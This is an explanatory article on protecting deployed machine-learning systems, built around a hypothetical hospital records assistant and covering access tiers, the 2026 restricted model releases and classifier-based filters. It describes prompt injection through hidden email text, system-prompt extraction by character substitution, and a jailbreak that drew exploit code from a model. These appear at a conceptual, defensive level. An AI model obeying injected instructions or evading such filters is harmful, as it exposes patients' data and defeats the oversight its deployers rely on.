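# Protecting deployed machine-learning systems and their data: access restriction, limits on use, and user education

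## What a deployed system consists of and how it can be harmed

A deployed machine-learning system is a trained model together with the software, interface, tools, storage and accounts through which people use it. The model itself is a large set of numbers, called weights, fitted to examples during training. It has no effect until someone runs it on a computer, gives it text or images, and uses the output. Protecting the system means protecting all of these parts and the data that moves between them, and keeping people from using a working system to harm others. Organisations do this mainly by restricting who may use the system, building limits into the software, imposing limits by contract or law, and teaching users.

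Hospitals are a useful example because their data is sensitive and they already use machine-learning systems widely. In September 2025, Stanford Medicine opened ChatEHR, an assistant that answers questions about a patient's electronic record, to about 7,000 physicians, nurse practitioners and similar staff (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*). Duke University's health system made a similar assistant, Scout, available to 8,306 accounts in July 2026. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout's first eleven months. Both assistants run on large language models, which read and write text. Suppose a hospital has a similar assistant that reads patient records and drafts letters but, unlike these two, can also send email.

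### The path of one request

A doctor is discharging a patient and types a request to the assistant: write to her family doctor, summarise the admission, and send it.

Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) explains that Stanford's AI assistant inherits the doctor's login to the hospital's record system, along with the identity of the patient whose chart is open. The doctor does not need a second password, but the assistant is only as safe as the permissions it inherits. Duke's security office raised this issue when it reviewed Scout. An early stand-alone version had relied on the record system to determine which patients a clinician could see, and did not enforce the rule itself. Duke fixed this before the wider launch.

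Next, hospital software fetches the relevant parts of the record, such as notes, laboratory results and medications. Stanford's software does this through FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data, and keeps frequently fetched data in a cache (a temporary store). The software then combines the doctor's prompt, the fetched record and the hospital's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, into one text. Because the model receives instructions and data together, it can treat a sentence inside a record or an email as an instruction. This weakness is known as prompt injection.

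Filters may check the text at this point. A filter is often a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as allowed and forbidden. Text that passes goes to the main model. Stanford's hospital routes every call to the main model through a gateway it runs itself, which handles authorisation and logging for models from several companies.

The model returns a letter and a tool call, which is a structured line of output that names an action, such as sending this text to this address. The model cannot send anything itself, so ordinary hospital software reads the tool call and either carries it out or rejects it. Another filter may check the outgoing letter. Then the doctor sees the result, the mail server delivers it, and the software logs the exchange.

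Almost every step leaves somebody with a copy.

| Step | What the data is | Who holds a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Account, time, which chart is open | The hospital |
| Prompt | The doctor's request, often with details about the patient | The hospital, in the assistant's software |
| Retrieved record | Notes, results, medications | The hospital: the original, a working copy and perhaps a cached one |
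| Filter | Prompt and record together | Whoever runs the filter: the hospital, the model's provider or a security company |
| Model | The same text, plus the reply | Whoever runs the model, at least while it computes the answer |
| Tool call | The letter and the address | The hospital's software and its mail service |
| Output | The finished letter | The hospital, and the recipient's mail service |
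| Log | Prompt, reply, account, patient, time | The hospital, and sometimes the provider |

The logs in the last row are easy to underrate. They remain after the request is finished, and they gather material from many charts in one place. Scout's logs for September 2025 to August 2026 hold 80,465 usable entries covering 37,002 patient records, and each entry links one user to one patient, one response and its citations. Duke sends the prompts and responses to a store reserved for protected health information, treating the log as being as sensitive as the chart. That seems right, because a thief who copied the store could learn a good deal about thousands of patients without accessing the record system.

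### Loss, attack and malicious use

Loss is a result, intended or not, in which data or a service that the hospital controlled is stolen, leaked, destroyed or unavailable. If the assistant puts the wrong address on the discharge letter and the mail server delivers it, the hospital has leaked a patient's history even though no adversary was involved.

In an attack, an adversary manipulates the system or takes something from it. Someone outside the hospital might send the ward an email with hidden text instructing the assistant to forward the next chart it opens. In a milder attack on the real Scout, Duke's security testers substituted characters in an unusual way and extracted more of the system prompt than its designers had intended. They also tried to pull data across from one patient to another, but failed. Their failure is encouraging, but Duke's own security office ran the tests, and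 the institute that built Scout reported the result.

Malicious use, or misuse, is harmful use of a working system, often by someone authorized to log in. Suppose a billing clerk asks the assistant to write to forty recently discharged patients about an unpaid balance, in the hospital's usual tone, and to put the clerk's own bank details at the bottom. The assistant writes the letters well and the mail server sends them, so the fraud goes ahead with both working as designed.

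These categories overlap, since most attacks aim at a loss of some kind. A model's error is a security problem only when it exposes data, as the wrong address does, or when someone provokes it on purpose. Clinicians testing a discharge summary at Duke found that the model sometimes misread doses and added them up wrongly. Such errors are dangerous, but they concern whether the model is good enough for the job rather than whether it is secure.

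### Three classical aims

The traditional aims of computer security are confidentiality, integrity and availability. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* defines them for software with machine-learning parts. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read sensitive data. Integrity means only authorised people can create or change it. Availability means the system stays up and is fast and accurate enough to be worth using. In an ordinary program these aims apply mainly to the database and the code, but with machine learning they also apply to the training data, the model, the prompts and the records of use. The attacker who sends the email with hidden text compromises the integrity of the assistant's behaviour to breach the confidentiality of a chart.

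*Green Lighting ML* (Gupta and Galinkin, 2020) applies the aims of confidentiality, integrity and availability to deployed models, and traces many of the problems to the hand-off from data scientists to engineers. The data scientists who build a model are best placed to know how it can fail, but the engineers who deploy it focus on uptime and scale and may never learn of those weaknesses. The paper cites a Microsoft survey of 28 companies, ten of them cybersecurity firms, in which 22 did nothing to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample is small and the figure is six years old, so it is weak evidence about companies now.

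For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had rare full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They found cruder attacks more probable than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. Adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a model err, were the focus of academic work at the time. They also found that weaknesses often lay in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so improving each model would not have removed them. They name no product and give no counts, so their findings are closer to testimony than to measurement. Duke's review six years later is fairly consistent with them. Of the four problems it found, only the leaking system prompt concerned the model's behaviour. The others were inherited permissions, an access group of more than 500 people that was too large for the existing review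 process, and audit logs that nobody could verify independently.

### Why misuse fits these aims badly

The billing clerk's use of the assistant preserves confidentiality, because reading patients' names and balances is part of the clerk's job. It also preserves integrity, because nobody has altered a record or tampered with the model, and availability, because the assistant keeps running throughout.

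The clerk's fraud could still count as a breach of confidentiality under the classical scheme if the hospital authorised the clerk to read balances only for genuine billing. This is fair as a matter of definition, but software cannot check why the clerk is reading them. *Security and Privacy* points out that a program can reason about accounts and inputs but has no information about the people behind them except what those inputs carry. For example, a nurse who opens her former husband's chart out of spite sends the same request as a nurse who is treating him.

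Later classifications treat misuse as a separate category. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish security risk, which comes from deliberate subversion or forced failure, from misapplication risk, which an ideal system poses when somebody uses it in a way its creators did not intend. Misapplication risk depends on how well the organisation can prevent, detect and stop misuse. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), add "misuse enablement" to the attacker's familiar goals of breaking availability, integrity and privacy. Misuse enablement means deliberately getting round technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

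The hospital wants the assistant to write billing letters, and no filter blocked the clerk's request. The fraud therefore counts as misapplication under Tan and colleagues' definition but falls outside NIST's category. A hospital that looked only for people defeating its filters would miss this fraud.

### Whose system, whose data

At least four parties have a stake in the discharge letter. The provider runs the model and offers it to others. The deployer, here the hospital, builds the model into its own work. The user is the doctor who sends the request. The patient is the person whose data the system processes, but she has no account and sees none of the settings. One organisation can fill more than one role. A hospital that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines is both provider and deployer.

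The provider, the hospital and the doctor have different interests. A provider that wants to catch misuse, or to stop rivals copying its model, has a reason to read and store prompts. The hospital would rather keep patient data in-house. Shah and colleagues list privacy and the institution's loss of control over how it uses language models among the problems with commercial tools, and Stanford built its own platform partly for these reasons. The doctor wants a quick answer and may not want every question recorded.

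Patients are in the weakest position. At Duke, every Scout user acknowledges an agreement under which the institution logs usage for safety monitoring, quality improvement and product development. The clinician accepts those terms, but much of the logged information is about the patient. Tan and colleagues found that the older literature on software risk similarly focuses mostly on risks to the organisation. In one taxonomy they examined, only one of twelve risks covers effects on users, society or the environment. In another, two of 64 risks concern users. Under these taxonomies, the clerk's fraud would count mainly as an embarrassment to the hospital, even though forty patients lost money.

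### Where the four kinds of defence act

Access restriction applies at login and determines who can use the system, and sometimes which version they get. Technical usage limits apply at every step from the prompt to the sent email. They determine what an admitted user can do, including which records the software will fetch, what the filters block and whether a tool call goes through. Legal usage limits come from contracts, licences, regulations and statutes, and define what people are allowed to do. They aren't tied to a single step and can't block a request by themselves. They rely on the prospect of consequences, so they work only if someone is likely to notice a violation. User education takes place before the request and affects what the doctor knows when deciding what to type, what to trust and where to send it.

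Scout has some version of each. Duke decided which accounts were eligible, and the software limits each task to one patient's chart. Users acknowledge an agreement, but Yeh and colleagues describe only a notice about logging and follow-up surveys, with no list of forbidden uses. Clinicians also take a course that lasts about eleven minutes on average. The course restricts access as well as teaching users, because Duke requires it before giving access. Four weeks after the launch, clinicians had completed it for only 32.2% of the eligible accounts, so most of those accounts did not yet have access.

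Official guidance now covers both data theft and misuse, but most of its detail is technical. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with six other agencies from the United States and four allied countries, lists confidentiality, integrity and availability as its first goal. In its conclusion, it advises deployers to prevent the theft of sensitive data and mitigate misuse. It recommends strict access controls, checks on all input, and logs of inputs and outputs. It includes a short passage on training users about passwords, phishing and data handling, and its advice on contracts concerns suppliers, not users.

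*Baseline Security Controls*, from the American research organisation RAND, divides the operating phase into products for outsiders and systems for internal work. The hospital assistant belongs to the second group. The paper calls for protecting data at rest (the stored log), in transit (the prompt on its way to the model) and in use (the record while the model processes it). For both settings, it recommends monitoring for misuse as well as unauthorised access. Neither of its lists for this phase includes user training or terms of use.

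This guidance does not cover every hospital. NSA (2024) presented its document as support for owners of national security systems and for defence companies. It is meant mainly for organisations that run an outside developer's model on their own premises or in a private cloud, and it excludes those that only use a system deployed by someone else. A clinic that subscribes to a finished chatbot is therefore outside its scope, however many patient records its staff paste in. NIST is preparing guidance closer to the hospital's case, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The title follows a September 2026 executive order telling US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The project keeps to the three classical aims and plans to cover five uses, including assistants built on language models and single agents, meaning models that act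 through tools. By October 2026 NIST had published a concept paper and an annotated outline for one of the five, predictive models, which does not cover a letter-writing assistant.

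## Restricting who can use a system

The hospital decides which of its staff may use the assistant, and the provider decides whether the hospital can have an account and which models that account can access.

A provider's most basic choice is whether to host a model or release its weights. If the provider hosts the model, every request goes through its machines, and it can refuse a customer, change the filters or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and the provider cannot recall the copies. The other forms of restriction depend on this choice because they don't bind anyone who has the weights.

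Authentication verifies a user's identity, usually with a password, a hardware key or an identity document, while authorisation determines what that user may do. For example, a hospital may let both doctors and billing clerks log in but allow only doctors to read laboratory results. Under a regional ban, a provider refuses service to users in certain countries, inferring their location from clues such as their internet address, phone number or payment card. Users can often get around those checks by relaying their traffic through another country.

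In a staged release, the developer gives a system to a small group and widens the group over time. With verified tiers, the developer offers several versions at once and gives more access to people who have shown who they are and why they need it.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI made staged release well known in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. It published a small version and held back the largest because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had trained and published a model of the same size. The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but anyone could copy the weights published at each stage, so OpenAI could not have reversed any of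 the releases.

OpenAI hosted the successor, GPT-3, from 2020 instead of publishing it. Toby Shevlane's paper *Structured Access* (2022) proposed this as a general practice. Developers would keep the weights and let people use the model through an interface the developers control, so that they can watch for misuse and tighten the rules when they find it. The drawback is that everyone else depends on the developer's decisions and, as became clear in 2026, on those of the developer's government.

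### The restricted releases of 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Instead, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The maintainers have since patched that flaw, which is better evidence of the model's ability than a benchmark score. According to Anthropic's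 *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

When Anthropic announced that expansion, it wrote that it did not yet have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*). Soon afterwards, on 9 June, it released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the public, had filters that sent questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to vetted partners.

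Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving either version to foreign nationals without a licence, whether they were abroad or in the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave the company roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some Glasswing members seem to have kept the older Mythos Preview, Techzine reported.

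Researchers at Amazon had triggered this by finding a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The administration also held that Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

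On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, while reserving the right to change the list at any time. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government early access to future models for testing.

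OpenAI faced the same concern before releasing a model. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, but at the government's request gave it to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). An executive order earlier that month had set up federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and described developers' participation as voluntary. OpenAI complied with the request but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration then approved a broad release, and the model became available to the public on 9 July (Quartz, 2026).

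Google followed on 30 September, saying it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now (Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026)).

Anthropic has since replaced its invitation list with an application process. On 6 October it opened three tiers for security professionals and began moving the Glasswing members into the highest. As in June, it offers its current model in two versions. Fable 5.2 is open to the public, and Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer filters, is available only to organisations that pass verification. Anthropic therefore restricts access to certain answers rather than to the underlying model.

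### How one programme verifies its applicants

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules for the three tiers. Each unlocks more of what the ordinary filters block.

| Tier | What it unlocks | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
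| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 |

To verify their identity, individuals show a physical passport, driving licence or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. These checks create a store of identity documents that would be valuable to thieves. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days.

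Applicants for Red Team Access must provide evidence of a track record. A testing firm can offer, for instance, a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm that has neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive-security certificates, and supply a redacted report, work order or client reference from the past twelve months. The firm must also state that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use, and uses phishing-resistant logins, though the published rules mention no inspection. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

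Approval changes only the cybersecurity filters. The biology filters stay in place, as do bans on extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. By default, members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Life scientists apply through a separate programme.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks. Individual members must have a paid plan and a physical security key, and must pass an identity check. OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees entry.

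### The argument for restriction

The argument for restricting who can use a system depends on four premises: the dangerous capability is not available elsewhere, the provider can tell good users from bad ones, the users it admits cannot pass their access on, and the harm prevented exceeds the loss to defenders and researchers who are shut out or slowed down.

**The capability is not available elsewhere.** Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former Facebook security chief, argued that the June order failed this condition. After reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research, he found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose, ABC News reported. He said hardly anyone in cybersecurity believed the order had a factual basis. In Anthropic's tests, every model, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in the Amazon report, and the Chinese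 model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, so its word alone would not settle the matter, but Stamos reached the same view from outside the company.

His criticism is strong against the June order but much weaker against the April restriction. The Amazon report showed routine work that many models could do. But Mythos Preview had found several flaws in Linux, the software that runs most of the world's servers, and chained them to take complete control of a machine. In April there was little sign that a public model could match that.

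Even so, the lead was short. On 26 June, less than twelve weeks after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting flaws, while producing about a third as much text. Two weeks later, OpenAI released Sol to the public with filters. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the leading closed ones by months. When an open-weight model reaches a given level of skill, its maker cannot vet the people who use it, and they can remove the refusals it was trained to give.

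Restricting access can be worthwhile even if it only delays the spread of a capability. Anthropic wrote in April that such capabilities would soon spread, and it presented Glasswing as a head start for defenders. On this view, restriction needs to work only until the worst flaws have been found and repaired. It is a temporary measure whose value depends on how fast people patch. A hospital whose software suppliers take a year to issue repairs gains little from a six-month lead. This view also implies that restrictions on a particular level of capability should end once open-weight models reach it, since after that they mostly hinder people who follow rules.

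Opponents of the June order also compared it to the US government's attempt in the 1990s to limit exports of strong encryption. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher, who noted that such efforts have generally failed. The comparison fits open-weight models well, since they, like encryption software, spread as files that anyone can copy. It fits hosted models less well, because users lost access to Fable 5 within hours, which no government ever achieved with encryption software.

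A request to write an exploit looks the same whether it comes from a tester or a thief, so verification programmes assess the person instead. Applicants prove their identity, employer and competence, but this doesn't show what they intend to do, so the provider can't reliably tell good users from bad ones. The hospital's billing clerk, who used the assistant to send patients false bank details, had a real name and a real job and would pass any identity check.

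Verification can still deter criminals, many of whom will go elsewhere rather than give investigators a lead by showing a passport. OpenAI also says that reviewing an account's activity over many conversations helps it distinguish persistent abuse from legitimate work that involves the same techniques. Verification should work fairly well against people who rely on anonymity. It should work worst against the adversary named in Lutnick's letter, a state intelligence service, which can supply genuine documents and set up a real company a year in advance.

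Access programmes are also subject to simple errors. OpenAI acknowledges that it had to remove some Daybreak Blue members after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and that it told them reapplying would not guarantee their return.

Access can spread beyond the people a provider approves. Users lend passwords, thieves steal them, and companies have opened fraudulent accounts to copy a model's behaviour. Providers can make this harder. OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak or build it into products for customers. Anthropic caps the number of people in its upper tiers and has not yet approved any product that lets a firm's customers put their own questions to the model. None of these measures controls where the output goes. A member who has legitimately obtained an exploit, which is a short piece of text, can email it to anybody.

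A tier system is also limited by the strength of the filters on its public version. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so a person who defeats Fable's filters gets part of what verification is supposed to guard, without any member's involvement. The government's worry in June was therefore reasonable in principle, whatever the merits of the Amazon report. Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, that only a universal one would unlock a whole class of behaviours, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June. It also wrote that it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks.

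It is hard to establish whether the harm these restrictions prevent exceeds the loss they cause. Nobody has published a count of the attacks they stopped, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The losses are easier to see. The June suspension took away a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the security and technology industries. OpenAI argued that a government list keeps the best tools from defenders and others.

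The April and June cases also differ on this premise. In April the public lost nothing it had been using, and the organisations best placed to repair widely used software gained a strong tool. In June everybody lost a working product for 18 days over a technique that unlocked nothing special. A defender of the order could answer that officials did not know this on the Friday, and that suspension is the right response to a potentially serious jailbreak because it can be undone. That argument fairly supports a pause of a few days if the evidence is shared. Yet Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which made it harder for the company to resolve. Anthropic accepts in the statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute.

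Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Girnus, a critic of the company, remarked that if a firm talks about its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

Together, the premises support briefly restricting a new capability if the provider gives it to people who can repair things. They give much less support to restricting a capability that several public models already have.

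### An independent researcher with no employer

Suppose a retired programmer looks for flaws in hospital software from home and lives partly on the rewards that companies pay for reporting them. She can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, and approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom the filters blocked in the morning and the programme approved that afternoon. The researcher was an early member of an earlier version of the programme, so approval may not usually be this fast.

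Writing a working exploit requires Red Team Access, which she cannot get because it is open only to organisations. Researchers often use such exploits to persuade sceptical suppliers that a flaw is real. Setting up a company would not help much, because a small firm without a recognised credential needs two certified testers. OpenAI's rules are similar. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Blue members get the same filters as everyone else. She also cannot join Daybreak if she lives in a region that OpenAI does not serve.

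Providers require an institutional affiliation so that they can hold an employer responsible as well as the applicant. But the rule sorts people by institution more than by trustworthiness, and it excludes some people who find flaws that institutions miss. A public record of past flaw reports might serve as well as a business registration. Anthropic already accepts a credit in the flaw catalogue from testing firms, and could plausibly accept one from an individual.

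### A verified firm with a compromised employee

An attacker could take over an employee's account at the hospital's testing firm, which has Red Team Access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes identity proofing from hardware keys. Identity proofing ties a real person to an account once, when the provider decides whether to trust them, so it does not protect against a stolen password. A hardware key protects each later login with a secret that never leaves the device. Because a fake login page cannot capture that secret, the key stops most such thefts.

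Neither helps if the attacker has planted malware on a computer where the employee is already logged in, or has bribed the employee. The firm then depends on narrower limits. At Anthropic, a Red Team member may use only accounts on the company's domain and devices that the organisation controls, with limits on outgoing network traffic. The seat cap reduces the number of people an attacker could bribe for access. The provider's monitoring may catch unusual requests, but possibly only after the attacker has obtained what they wanted.

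The lowest tier, Defense Access, has looser restrictions. Until 15 December 2026, it lets programs log in with API keys (long passwords for software) that last up to seven days, so a thief who copies a key on its first day could use it for most of a week. On Anthropic's Team plan, the tier applies to every user in the organisation, so a clinic that obtained it for its one security specialist would also loosen the filters for its receptionists. A larger hospital can avoid this by limiting the tier to a role or workspace for its security staff, separate from the assistant that drafts letters.

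### A foreign national on a hospital's staff

American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. If an American hospital's assistant had run on Fable 5 in June, a Filipino nurse working there on a work visa could not lawfully have used it under the order without a licence, even with a valid login.

The hospital could not easily have excluded only her. Its assistant inherits her identity and permissions from the record system, where there is no reason to store her nationality. To comply, the hospital would have had to link personnel files to clinical logins, in effect sorting its staff by nationality. Anthropic's decision to suspend access for everyone spared hospitals that task, but the doctors also lost the tool.

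The order also serves its stated purpose poorly in the nurse's case. She has no connection with foreign military intelligence, and a foreign service could just as well recruit an American citizen. A rule based on nationality is quick to write, and export law already works that way. Within two weeks, however, Lutnick had switched to a test based on whether the government trusted the employer. His letter of 26 June exempted the foreign employees of every organisation on the approved list, which is close to how the companies' own verified tiers work. The letter would not have helped the nurse, because it covered only Mythos 5, and Fable 5 remained under control until 30 June.

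Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, suggested that companies with foreign staff identify which users could access the two models, and check for software that might still call them indirectly, for example as a fallback when another model fails. A hospital that sends every request through a single gateway, as Stanford's does, can check for these calls and switch models in one place. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. But a replacement may misread doses in ways the hospital's clinicians have never tested for, so the hospital would need to test it on discharge letters in advance.

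## Technical limits on what users can do

The provider and the hospital can still limit what the assistant does for people who have access to it. They can train the model to refuse some requests, filter prompts and outputs, cap each person's use, switch features off, and suspend accounts. These limits rely on different information, which largely determines what each can stop.

### What each limit can detect

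Developers can train refusal into the model itself by rewarding it for declining certain requests, so that it later declines similar ones. This needs no extra software, and the model can take the whole conversation into account, but an adversary writes much of that conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran thousands of jailbreaks aimed at chemical-weapons information against a version of Anthropic's Claude that had only this training, and it blocked 14% of them. They had already discarded prompts that failed on a model with no refusal training, so these were fairly good attacks. The model would be much more likely to refuse a plainly worded harmful request.

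Newer models are not always better at handling harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the underlying model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved its behaviour.

A classifier is a separate model, so a prompt that works against the main model will not necessarily get past it. A classifier on prompts can stop a request before the main model processes it, and one on outputs can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. Neither can detect what the user will do with the answer, so the billing clerk's letters would pass both. A simpler check, in which the hospital's software compares the account number in each outgoing letter with the hospital's own, would stop the fraud without machine learning.

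Rate limits cap requests per minute or hour, and quotas cap the total over a longer period. Both only count requests, so an adversary can't get around them by disguising the wording. If a clerk used a model to write forty letters to patients, a limit of ten an hour would spread the letters over several hours, and a patient might ring to complain in that time. But the limit has to be high enough for the busiest honest user, and it can't prevent a single dangerous answer. Rate limits also slow down people who collect a model's answers in order to copy it.

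Disabling a feature is the most reliable way to limit what users can do. No prompt can make a hospital's AI assistant send email if its software has no mail tool, but doctors must then send every discharge letter themselves.

Suspension relies on an account's history. According to an older statement by Anthropic, the company tracks violations by users and customers, acts automatically when they pass a threshold, and has staff review doubtful cases. Suspension usually comes after some harm has been done, and the person can return under another name. It also suits the hospital poorly, because the provider may see only the hospital's account, and suspending it over one clerk would take the assistant away from every doctor. Tan and colleagues point out that a platform cannot easily tell whether its customers are causing harm if it has no access to their data.

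Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and others that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of illicit copying, all the operations used models less capable than Fable and Mythos. This would be expected if Fable's stronger filters worked, but Fable was on sale for only about two months of that period, and the report covers only a selection of the misuse that Anthropic noticed.

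### How constitutional classifiers work

Anthropic built its constitutional classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that names permitted and restricted subjects. The chemical-weapons version permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not help acquiring restricted chemicals. Listing permitted subjects keeps the classifier from blocking everything that mentions a chemical.

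Sharma and colleagues generated most of their training data from this list. A model without refusal training wrote questions on the listed subjects, then harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed any refusals. The researchers varied the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and applying known jailbreak styles, and had a model invent further attacks. They added harmless material, including prompts and outputs from paid contractors rather than real customers, and trained language models on all the data. When a new danger appears, developers can edit the list and generate new data without waiting for real attacks.

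In the first generation, one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer as the main model generated it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and stopped the answer if the estimate crossed a threshold. Users could therefore watch an answer appear as usual, but the system could not take back what they had already read.

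Attackers found ways to disguise a request and its answer so that each looked harmless alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so they ran a cheaper check before it.

That check, a linear probe, uses numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. It averages the scores over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. Training the probe is difficult because each example has one label for a whole exchange, while the probe must judge each token as it comes, and a harmful answer often begins harmlessly. The training method therefore gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful, and doesn't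 penalize it for passing a harmless opening.

When the probe's score is high, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on a month of real traffic in shadow mode, where it judged exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters for Fable 5.1 have the same two-stage design, and their training data is weighted towards long tasks that agents carry out.

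A probe reads a model's internal activations, so only whoever runs the model can use one. A hospital that rents a model through an interface has to rely on the provider's probe or add its own filter, which can read only text.

### What the tests found

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a first prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. No one reported a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. A later version cut the jailbreak success rate in an automated test from 86% to under 5%, while raising refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The human testers never attacked this version,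 so the best evidence of strength and the best evidence of usability come from different systems. The refusal figure also rests on only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs for the second generation. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if a single attack obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

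| Design | Computing cost, relative to the last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers (last generation) | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

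The reduction in computing is the best supported of these results. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for traffic on one of the company's large models. The same page reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, but that is relative to the 0.38% in the first paper. The drop is about a third relative to the last-generation system in the table.

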